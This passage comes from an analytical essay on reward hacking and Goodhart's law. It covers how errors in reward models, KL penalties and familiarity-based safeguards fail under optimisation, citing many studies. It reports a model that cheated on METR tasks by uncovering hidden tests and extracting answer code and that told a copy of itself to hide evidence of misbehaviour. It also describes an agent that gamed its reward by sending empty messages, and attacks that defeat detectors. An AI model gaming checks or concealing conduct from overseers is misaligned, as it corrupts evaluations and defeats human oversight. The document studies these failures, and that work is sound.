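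METR counted it as cheating when GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a fault in the test environment or used a strategy the task prohibited. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to judge its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. The result depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

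| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with skills it didn't show, and puts the estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving out cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also notes that the wording of its prompts and tasks may affect how often a model cheats.

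METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish, because it had seen confidential information. It says that the review did not change its conclusions.

GPT-5.6 Sol tried to uncover hidden tests. That is closer to what Turner's evaluation-child does than editing a visible test would be, because the model was finding out how somebody would judge its work. But METR was measuring ability and didn't offer the model a choice between finishing the task and getting a high score, so the result doesn't meet Turner's condition for a reward-seeker.

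### What cheating reveals about motives

The same cheating could have several causes. A model might want a high score, or it might regard a passed test as the definition of a finished task. It might also be repeating habits that worked in training, without having anything that counts as a goal. Its written reasoning isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Turner points out that when a model writes about getting a higher reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating the way AIs talk in its training text.

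Direct interference with the reward signal would be better evidence. Zhong and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models on tasks that were easy to game. Some of the models went on to alter their own reward function and the code that trained them. Turner emphasises that this happened in well under 1 per cent of trials, even though the reward function was obviously faulty, and considers this support for his view. The low rate does count against a strong and general desire for reward in those models, but they were much less capable than current ones.

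Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) are more worried about where such shortcuts lead. In their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, they argue that a model trained on flawed scores may learn a general strategy of treating its evaluator as something to study and exploit, separate from the task. They say experiments suggest that small shortcuts can then develop into deception and attempts to hide the model's intentions. If they are right, ordinary training could gradually produce the grader-exploiting agent that Turner advises people not to design. Their explanation of why this happens is still a hypothesis, and it doesn't show how often training would produce such an agent.

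None of this behaviour requires a search over all possible plans. A coding agent tries a few approaches, and an editable test file is easy to find. Turner is therefore probably right that a global argmax poorly describes how current agents think. But this offers limited reassurance, because an agent that considers only a few plans can still do harm if one of them exploits an obvious loophole. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

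METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, reasoning that if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, it would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. A future model that misbehaved much less might worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection. In incidents OpenAI shared with METR, GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A system that succeeded in such concealment could also pass a test like Turner's, which infers a system's goals from its choices while researchers are watching.

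## Disputed point: how fast a score stops tracking the goal

Whatever an agent's motives, the harm from exploiting a grader depends partly on the grader's errors. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it a target. The law doesn't specify how soon or how badly the measure fails. The highest-scoring of many options might be slightly worse than expected, no better than a random choice, or much worse than a random choice.

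### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose each of 1,000 options has a score equal to its true value plus an error, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Value and error have the same spread, so each makes up half of the winning score on average, and the winner's true value averages about 2.3.

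Anyone who took the score at face value would be disappointed. But the average option is worth 0, and only about one option in 90 is worth more than 2.3. Further selection also keeps helping:

| Options compared | Average winning score | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove the general rule for normal distributions, with values and scores each measured in standard deviations from their means:

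expected value of the winner = ρ × expected highest score

Here ρ is the correlation between score and value, about 0.71 in the example. The proof splits each option's value into ρ times its score and a remainder unrelated to the score. Choosing by score therefore doesn't change the remainder's average, which stays at zero.

A grader with no errors would get a value of 3.24 from 1,000 options. The noisy grader needs about 250,000 options to reach the same value. In this model, errors increase the amount of search required but never make search harmful.

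### When large errors are common

The result changes if the errors have a heavier *tail*, meaning that their probability falls more slowly as they get larger. Suppose values are still standard normal, but the probability that an error exceeds x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. One error in 1,000 then exceeds 10, which almost never happens with a standard normal distribution.

An option that scores 3.5 is now worth about 1.4 on average, one that scores 10 about 0.4, and one that scores 100 about 0.04. Hardly any option has a true value near 100, so a score of 100 almost certainly comes from an ordinary option with an enormous error. The best of 1,000 options typically scores about 10 and the best of a million about 100, so most of the benefit of searching disappears as the search grows.

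If the errors in the scores are independent of the options' values, giving an option a higher value can only improve its chance of winning, whatever its error. The winner's expected value therefore can't fall below the average of all the options. Independent errors can make selection no better than a random choice, but it becomes worse than random only if the errors favour bad options over good ones.

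### Ordinary disappointment and unfamiliar territory

*Embedded Agency* uses a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. A basketball team that drafts players by height alone can illustrate all of them:

- *Regressional*: height and skill are imperfectly correlated, so the tallest candidate is usually not the best player.
- *Extremal*: at very unusual heights the relationship itself changes, for example because the condition that made someone so tall also makes it hard to run.
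- *Causal*: the coach gives the players thick-soled shoes, which increase their measured height without improving their play.
- *Adversarial*: candidates learn the rule and wear thick soles to the trial.

The normal example above is purely regressional. Data from ordinary options are enough to correct for it, because they show how far to reduce each score to get a realistic expectation. The extremal form is harder to anticipate. A relationship that holds among players between 1.8 and 2.1 metres tall may not hold at 2.6 metres, and no amount of data from the ordinary range can show whether it does. "Embedded Agency" compares the difference to that between interpolation and extrapolation.

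### A rare output that wins

An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2026), shows how a scoring method can be reliable on common outputs and still give the worst one the highest score. A language model has three possible replies to a prompt. Each reply has a true quality, which is the probability that it is acceptable, and a score, which is 60 per cent quality and 40 per cent some irrelevant feature that the reward model has learned to score highly.

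| Reply | How often the original model gives it | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The score correctly ranks A above B, and these two make up 98 per cent of the original model's replies. Across all its replies, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.88. But C has the highest score. Gans shows that as training with a KL penalty optimises the score more strongly, the model ends up always giving C, and average quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

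Best-of-N sampling, which draws N replies and keeps the highest-scoring, shows where the decline begins. C wins whenever it appears at all:

| Replies drawn | Chance that C wins | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.81 |
| 25 | 40% | 0.70 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

A few draws help, because they usually replace B with A. By 19 draws, the selected reply is worse on average than an unselected one. A tester who read 50 of the original model's replies would have a 36 per cent chance of not seeing C.

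Every score lies between 0 and 1, so none of the errors here is large. The harm arises because the irrelevant feature is strongest in the worst reply. In Gans's general formula, training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each quality level by a factor that depends on how the irrelevant feature is distributed among replies of that quality. If the distribution is the same at every level, the factor cancels and training still raises quality. If the feature is stronger in bad replies, the factor shifts probability towards them, and this shift grows as the penalty weakens.

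### Weak and strong forms of the law

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, and calculate the correlation between measure and goal within the top-scoring fraction of options as that fraction shrinks. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if the correlation falls to about zero, so that further optimisation is useless, and *strong* if it becomes negative, so that further optimisation does harm.

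Their simplest theorem concerns a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error with an exponential distribution. If the error averages 0.2, selecting the top 20 per cent of options raises the average goal from 0.5 to about 0.81. Selecting only the top 1 per cent, or the top millionth, raises it no further. The exponential distribution is memoryless, which means that once an error has passed some level, the expected excess is the same whatever that level is. An even higher score therefore gives no more information about the goal.

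With normal distributions the correlation also tends to zero, but extremely slowly. In the earlier example it falls from 0.71 among all options to about 0.25 among the top 0.1 per cent. But the average value of the selected options keeps rising, as the first table showed. A low correlation among the top-scoring options means that the score is poor at ranking them against one another, not that selecting them was a mistake.

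Power-law errors, such as those with probability 1/x³, can produce the strong form. An option with a low true value needs a large error to reach a high score. Under a power law, the higher the level an error passes, the more it exceeds that level on average. Low-value options that reach a high score therefore tend to overshoot it and take the highest places. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on selection in such cases. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, it may be counter-productive to select fewer than the top 49 per cent. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require 0.99995.

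In this case, the harm is a loss of earlier gains. The errors are still independent of the goal, so the average falls back towards that of a random option and no further. El-Mhamdi and Hoang get a much worse result when the tail of the error depends on the goal. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet selecting on the measure drives the expected goal towards minus infinity. This happens because selection favours the goal values with the heaviest error tails, which in this example are the worst ones.

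A simpler example with unequal error variances shows the mechanism. Suppose 99 per cent of options have standard normal values and errors. The other 1 per cent are all worth −10, and their errors are normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. These bad options make up about a quarter of the options that score above 4, and 98 per cent of those that score above 6.

Such dependence could arise when a system changes the world it is scored on. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender whose suggestions alter its user's preferences, and find that even this simple feedback can produce the strong form. Tests on a fixed set of data wouldn't reveal this effect, because the data don't respond to the recommendations. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this work with a formalisation that doesn't assume independence.

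### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers often use a KL penalty to keep a model close to its original behaviour, where they hope the reward model is accurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that whether this works depends on the tail of the reward model's errors. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than every exponential curve as x grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

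Their first theorem applies when the rewards of the original model's replies are heavy-tailed. For any target reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy stays within the limit and has an average reward above the target. Such a policy can behave like the original model almost all the time, but with probability c/t give a reply whose reward is above some very high value t. Those replies alone add at least c to the average reward.

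The table gives the KL cost of adding 10 to the average reward in this way, in natural-log units.

| t | How often the new policy exceeds t | KL cost if the original probability is 1/t³ | KL cost if it is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 reply in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 reply in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10 |

In the heavy-tailed case, extreme rewards are already common enough that a policy can make them slightly more common while diverging almost not at all from the original model. In the light-tailed case, they are so rare that the divergence needed never shrinks. A policy that differs from the original in one reply out of 100,000 is also hardly any more useful, unless those few replies are enormously valuable. Kwa and colleagues use the term *catastrophic Goodhart* for this outcome, in which the reward can rise without limit while true utility stays at the original model's level.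 "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster.

A KL penalty does help under stricter conditions. If value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty towards zero raises the expected true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for a system that accepts any output scoring above a threshold, so the difference between light and heavy tails isn't specific to KL divergence. If the error's tail is heavy enough, and sufficiently heavier than the value's, the expected value returns to the average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls faster than every exponential curve, the expected value grows without limit. The plateau that El-Mhamdi and Hoang found for exponential errors lies on the border between these cases.

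The negative theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow under an ordinary KL penalty, in which case true value could grow too. They are more concerned about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed level. If a model occasionally gives a reply that exploits the reward model, making that exploit more extreme can raise the reward without increasing the KL divergence. Once the reward is large, the model can raise it further by letting the quality of its other replies fall, which leaves more of the allowed divergence for exploits.

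A bounded reward would rule out this particular failure. It would not rule out Gans's, whose rewards are all bounded.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues also measured the rewards given by two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat.

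The rewards Pythia gave to random text and those Starling gave to Llama's text both looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's rewards for random text were ambiguous. Llama's text is the more relevant test because developers optimise a working language model rather than a generator of random tokens.

Sampling can easily miss extreme rewards, so the researchers also ran an automated search for sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence it found was of little use to a policy. Llama was so unlikely to write it that giving it in 1 per cent of replies would add about 13 units of KL divergence, and this would raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

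These results suggest that the failure described by the first theorem did not threaten these two models. They are weaker evidence about the errors in the rewards, because the researchers measured whole rewards and had no true values to subtract. The models are also small and old by current standards. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the independence assumption behind their reassuring theorems holds in practice. They also warn that future rewards may come from quantities that are often heavy-tailed in the real world. Money is an obvious candidate, as in the earlier trading example.

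### An experiment with a "gold" reward

To measure when a score stops tracking a goal, researchers need to know the true value of every output. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton substituted a "gold" reward model for human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

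The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Two simple curves fitted the gold score, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model:

best-of-N: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depended on the proxy. In the model with normal distributions, the winner's true value rises almost in proportion to d, so a alone would describe ordinary regressional error. The b term represents whatever makes the gold score bend downwards, which independent normal errors can't do.

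For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 draws to reach. Halving b doubles the height of the peak and moves it to a KL divergence of 25, which takes about 200 billion draws. These values are illustrative, but they show how much further a designer could optimise with a somewhat better proxy.

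Larger proxy models did better in the experiment. As the number of parameters grew, the constants changed smoothly and the decline became less severe. The effect of more training data was less regular, and Gao and colleagues did not find an equally clean rule for it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still describes their work as lacking an explicit law for data.

The experiment's main weakness is that its "true" reward was another model. The gold score fell when the language model found outputs that the two reward models scored differently, and people might have agreed with either score. The gold model could also share faults with proxies trained on its labels. In that case, the gold score would keep rising while people became less satisfied, and the real turning point would come earlier than the measured one.

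Later work found a similar pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between pairs of replies. Instead of a gold score, it used the share of comparisons a model won, as judged by GPT-4. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the data don't single out one formula. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length didn't remove the decline. This replication shares the original's main weakness, because GPT-4 is also a learned judge.

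### Learned verifiers and exact ones

Computer programs can avoid this problem, because running a program shows whether it gives the right outputs. Reddy and Karmakar compared this exact check with learned verifiers that score a program without running it. In their smallest test, the search had to find a short program that reproduced eight input–output pairs. The learned verifier was a simple statistical model that counted which instructions appeared and in what order.

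A random program matched about 8 per cent of the pairs. Running 2,048 programs and choosing the best raised this to 83 per cent. When the learned verifier was used to choose, the match rate peaked at around 512 programs, then fell to 10 per cent at 2,048. Gao and colleagues reported a similar rise and fall, but here it was measured against an exact standard.

The fall did not recur in a larger version with about ten billion possible programs. The simple verifier reached 19 per cent with 256 programs and stayed close to that with 4,096. A stronger learned verifier reached 36 per cent with 4,096 and was still improving. Reddy and Karmakar had registered a prediction that the simple verifier would collapse, and they report that it did not.

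They also asked two language models to judge Python programs without running them, and measured the quality of each judge's choice as a share of what the exact check would have achieved. As the number of programs rose from 2 to 32, the share fell from 84 to 73 per cent for the weaker judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 86 to 82 per cent for the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger judge's drop was small enough to be due to chance. Many of the problems were easy for the model writing the programs, and choosing from 32 is mild selection, so the test doesn't show how a strong judge would perform on hard problems under much stronger selection.

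The clearest collapse occurred in reinforcement learning. Reddy and Karmakar trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps on short programming problems. One run used a fixed learned verifier as its reward. Two others regularly updated the same verifier with fresh labels for 10 per cent of the model's recent programs. A fourth executed every program to determine the reward.

| Source of reward | Final reward in training | Final result when run | Best result during training |
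|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed verifier | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Verifier updated with a language model's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Verifier updated by running 10% of programs | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Running every program | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

With the fixed verifier, the model ended up writing very short, useless programs, although its final training reward was the highest of the four runs. Checking one program in ten against reality prevented most of the loss. But the table covers only one run of each kind, and the researchers deliberately chose a weak verifier to observe the collapse. Even the run with exact rewards finished well below its best result, so errors in the reward may not explain the whole decline in the others.

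An automatic check of answers can be exact and still miss a difference the designer may care about. Wang and colleagues point out that a system rewarded for correct final answers gets the same reward for sound reasoning as for a lucky guess with an invented justification.

### Which errors turn disappointment into collapse

The mathematical results depend on the type of error. In the second and third rows of the table, the values have lighter tails than the errors.

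| Errors | True value of the winner as selection increases |
|---|---|
| Independent of value, normal | Keeps rising, more and more slowly |
| Independent of value, exponential | Levels off |
| Independent of value, power law | Rises, then falls back towards the average |
| Favour bad options at high scores | Can fall below the average, sometimes without limit |

The last row matters most for safety because it is the only one where the selected option is worse than a random one. It is also the most plausible description of many learned rewards. A reward model that gives higher scores for length or an authoritative tone will make the same error on every reply with that feature, and the easiest way for a system to add the feature is often to neglect the substance.

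A score can correlate well with quality overall and still lead to a bad choice. Gans's score had a correlation of 0.88 with quality, yet the reply it ranked highest was the worst one. Reddy and Karmakar found that a poorly correlated score can still be useful for selection. The weaker language-model judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the test results, but using them to select among 32 programs achieved about 74 per cent of what the exact check could. Selection depends only on how the score ranks the options, especially near the top, while an ordinary correlation mostly reflects the options in the middle.

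For the same reason, a designer can't solve the problem just by rescaling the scores. When Reddy and Karmakar adjusted the judge's scores to match the average results of real tests, its predictions became about 30 per cent more accurate. But the adjustment kept the programs in the same order, so the same ones would win. It also made the worst overestimates larger, because the judge's scores had been too low on average and the adjustment raised them.

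*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. Training data are finite and nobody can fully specify what people want, so the learned objective will certainly differ from the goal. Because developers can't describe this difference mathematically, they can't tell whether it is harmless or will lead to collapse, or locate the breaking point in advance. The paper concludes that AI development needs a principled limit on optimisation.

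Their point about prediction is well supported. The turning point depends on rare outputs that ordinary testing may never produce, and in Reddy and Karmakar's experiments it appeared in one set of programs but not in a larger one. Their claim about the default is weaker, because failing to rule out a collapse is not evidence that one is likely. The stronger learned verifier kept improving at every level of selection the researchers tried, and both reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light tails.

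Developers who can check some of the selected outputs against the real goal can watch for the turning point instead of having to predict it. Reddy and Karmakar's 10 per cent checks helped by correcting the verifier during training. The researchers also expected the verifier's average error on the checked programs to show when the model was exploiting the verifier, but the error was almost unrelated to the exploitation, with a rank correlation of 0.06.

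## Disputed point: whether staying close to familiar behaviour is safe

Designers who can't predict when a score will stop tracking their goal can try to keep the system where the score has already proved reliable. According to Wang and colleagues, the usual failure occurs when strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. Conservative concepts, quantilizers and KL penalties are all meant to prevent this by keeping the system near known cases. All three depend on that region being safe, and on designers being able to define it well enough to keep the search inside it.

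Yudkowsky had doubts about whether staying close to familiar behaviour is safe when he proposed conservative concepts. He warns on Arbital that a system that relies on conservatism needs a definition of it with no loopholes, and that even a simple, narrow concept may include a few dangerous things that a strong search could find.

### Searching inside a learned boundary

Image classifiers provided early evidence. An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. For example, a network may label a photograph of a lion as a library after changes that no person would notice. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, looked for images that meant nothing to people but that networks trained on photographs or handwritten digits would classify as familiar objects. They searched by evolution or by repeatedly adjusting the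 pixels to raise the network's score, and found "fooling images" that the networks classified with 99.99 per cent confidence, including white noise labelled as a lion.

A fooling image is much like a molecular smiley, because the learned concept includes it and nobody thought to label it a negative example. Random testing is unlikely to reveal the problem. Suppose a classifier adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of +1 or −1. Randomly raising or lowering every pixel by 0.01 typically shifts the total by about 1, because most of the changes cancel out. A search that matches the sign of each change to the sign of the pixel's weight shifts the total by 100.

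These networks had to assign every image to a class they knew, so they weren't conservative. A reader of Yudkowsky's page suggested that training a classifier on adversarial examples might produce a more conservative concept.

### Unfamiliar images that look likely

Another way to exclude white noise is to train a *generative model*, which learns how probable different images are, and reject any image it rates as improbable. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that these ratings alone couldn't identify the training images or others like them. Models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than the photographs. For one simplified kind of model, the paper showed that this effect occurs whatever the model's parameters, so further training couldn't remove it.

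The models seemed to capture low-level statistics instead of what the images showed, which can mislead. Suppose a model treats an image as 3,072 independent numbers, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Under this model, an image whose numbers vary only half as much has a probability density about e^1152 times that of a typical training image. Yet the model would almost never produce such an image, because there are vastly more high-contrast images than low-contrast ones. The image with the highest density is completely flat, so a system that measured familiarity by density and searched for the most familiar image would produce one unlike any in its training data.

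The paper notes that other measures and training methods do detect unfamiliar inputs, so the failure does not show that all such detectors fail. For instance, a detector could also reject images that are suspiciously likely.

### Detectors under attack

More recent detectors often recognise unfamiliar inputs well until somebody searches for ways to fool them. *RODEO* (2025) tested detectors before and after an attack that searched for small, damaging changes to the images. The table shows the percentage of the time that a detector rated a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing would score 50. *Adversarial training* means including attacked images in the training data.

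| Images | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 93.1 | 0.0 | 87.4 | 70.2 |
| MNIST digits | 98.4 | 0.0 | 99.4 | 94.6 |
| Head CT scans | 96.1 | 0.0 | 87.3 | 68.6 |
| Covid-19 images | 89.2 | 0.0 | 79.6 | 58.3 |

A score of zero means the attack reversed the detector's judgement every time. Adversarial training prevented much of the damage, but not on every dataset. On MVTec-AD, an image dataset for detecting manufacturing defects, the score still fell from 61.5 to 14.9.

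To detect unfamiliar inputs well under attack, a classifier must be trained against attacks on both familiar and unfamiliar data. *HALO* (2025) shows with a two-dimensional example that making the classifier itself robust isn't enough, even when a perfect solution exists. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that training against one kind of attack also helped against others. Researchers were still proposing defences in 2026, including the one in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026).

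These attackers can usually calculate how each pixel affects the detector, whereas an agent looking for a cheap burrito may learn only whether a design passes. But the attackers are limited to small changes, while the agent could propose any design. The results are therefore a reason not to trust a narrow boundary that has been exposed only to ordinary examples. They also support the reader's suggestion, since detectors whose training included deliberate attacks resisted them much better.

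### An imitator in a new situation

Quantilizers and KL penalties depend on a reference policy instead of a concept boundary. Designers would like the reference to be the behaviour of people they trust, but in practice it is a model trained to predict that behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this substitution can make a KL limit unreliable.

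Staying close to a good imitation of people doesn't guarantee staying close to how people actually behave. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 0.1 per cent because its training data can't rule it out. The model is still an excellent imitation. An agent that matches the model exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it, but an infinite one from the people, because the agent sometimes takes an action they never take.

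Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computer program that might be generating the people's behaviour. It gives shorter programs a higher initial probability, with each extra bit halving it. Suppose a simple event is about to happen for the first time. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the people well.
2. Write a twin that behaves identically until the event, then switches to pursuing high reward.
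3. Describing the event, the reward and the search takes some number of extra bits, Δ. The twin's initial probability is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the original program.
4. The two programs make the same predictions until the event, so no earlier observation can change this ratio.
5. After the event, the imitator still gives reward-seeking behaviour at least a 2^−Δ share of its probability. An agent that always behaves this way has a KL divergence of at most about Δ bits from the imitator.

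Cohen and Hutter used a similar twin, which predicted zero reward, to make their earlier agent cautious, but here the twin creates a loophole. If Δ is 20, the imitator might switch to seeking reward only about once in a million times. An agent with a total KL allowance of 20 bits, or about 14 nats (natural-log units), can switch every time and keep seeking reward indefinitely.

More data about the people helps surprisingly little. Simple unprecedented events become harder to find as the data grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

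Some other limits, such as a limit on total variation distance, are worse than a KL limit. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. With a limit of 1 per cent, an agent could follow its reward-maximising plan about 1 per cent of the time, even if the reference policy never would. A KL limit would at least prevent this, because it forbids anything the reference policy never does.

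The theorem matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward signal. The theorem also applies to an imitator that no computer can run exactly. It proves that a bad policy exists within the limit but doesn't show that training would find it.

### A teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained to predict text, played the student. The agent received reward when another model rated the student's replies as positive in tone. The agent's reference policy was also Mixtral, and the researchers capped the agent's total KL divergence from that policy at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

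With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student usually answered with silence too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few empty messages used much of the 20 nats, but Mixtral then predicted more silence, so further empty messages used very little. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. A limit of 10 nats was too small for the complete change, but the agent still used most of it moving towards silence.

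GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations and judged which was better and which was more complex or unpredictable. The table shows how often each teacher won. The less optimised teacher usually won both comparisons.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11% to 89% | 4% to 96% |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15% to 85% | 29% to 71% |
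| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 18% to 82% | 14% to 86% |

Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token, because the average can make a limit look stricter than it is. A limit of 20 nats over a 256-token conversation is less than 0.08 nats per token. The same total limit allows even less per token in longer conversations, yet these had at least as large a share of empty messages, because more of each conversation came after the switch.

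They also doubt that a teacher keeps saying nothing in even one in 22,000 real conversations, roughly the frequency needed for 10 nats to cover the change. If they are right, the agent stayed close to the model while moving much further from the people whose writing the model had learned from. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to being the best way to earn reward, and because the outcome was bad rather than catastrophic.

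### Counting only what every plausible model allows

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps every sufficiently plausible model of the people it imitates, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The pessimistic imitator takes the first action with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.5. The remaining 0.1 is its probability of asking for help.

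If the imitator keeps the true model in its set, it never gives an action a higher probability than the people would. Any KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the people, which closes the loophole. In an earlier paper, Cohen and two co-authors proved that the true model stays in the set with high probability if the threshold for keeping models is low enough. They also showed that requests for help become rare over time.

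This is the clearest support here for conservative concepts. The pessimistic imitator excludes an action if even one plausible hypothesis excludes it, just as a conservative concept of a burrito excludes an object if even one plausible hypothesis does. But nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues think a group of separately trained models might be a step towards it, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

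### Which distance to keep small

Even with a trustworthy reference policy, designers have to choose how to measure distance from it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive a measure from a new definition of reward hacking. They call the reference the *base policy*, and a reward function is a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. Requiring correlation excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and the comparison with the base policy gives a clear threshold for failure.

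Their theorem limits how much harm optimisation can do:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy, and r is the correlation. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², compares how often the new and base policies visit each combination of situation and action. It is the ratio of the new policy's frequency to the base policy's, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

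The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − r². Changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most the square root of the product of that variance and χ². Suppose the proxy rises by 0.8 and χ² is 1. If r is 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.40. If r is 0.5, this lower bound falls to −0.13, so an improvement is no longer guaranteed.

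Chi-squared (χ²) divergence penalises large increases in rare behaviour much more than KL divergence does. Raising the probability of one reply from one in a million to one in 100 adds only about 0.08 nats to KL divergence, but about 100 to χ². A χ² penalty therefore discourages rare exploits of heavy-tailed errors much more strongly.

Measuring the situations an agent reaches also matters. If an agent's chance of an irreversible mistake rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent at each step, its actions look almost unchanged, but over 100 steps its chance of making the mistake rises from about 10 to 63 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a broad class of penalties based only on differences between actions can't guarantee an improvement in true reward. This is a problem for conservative planning if it checks only whether each step is familiar, because a series of familiar steps can still take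 the agent into an unfamiliar situation.

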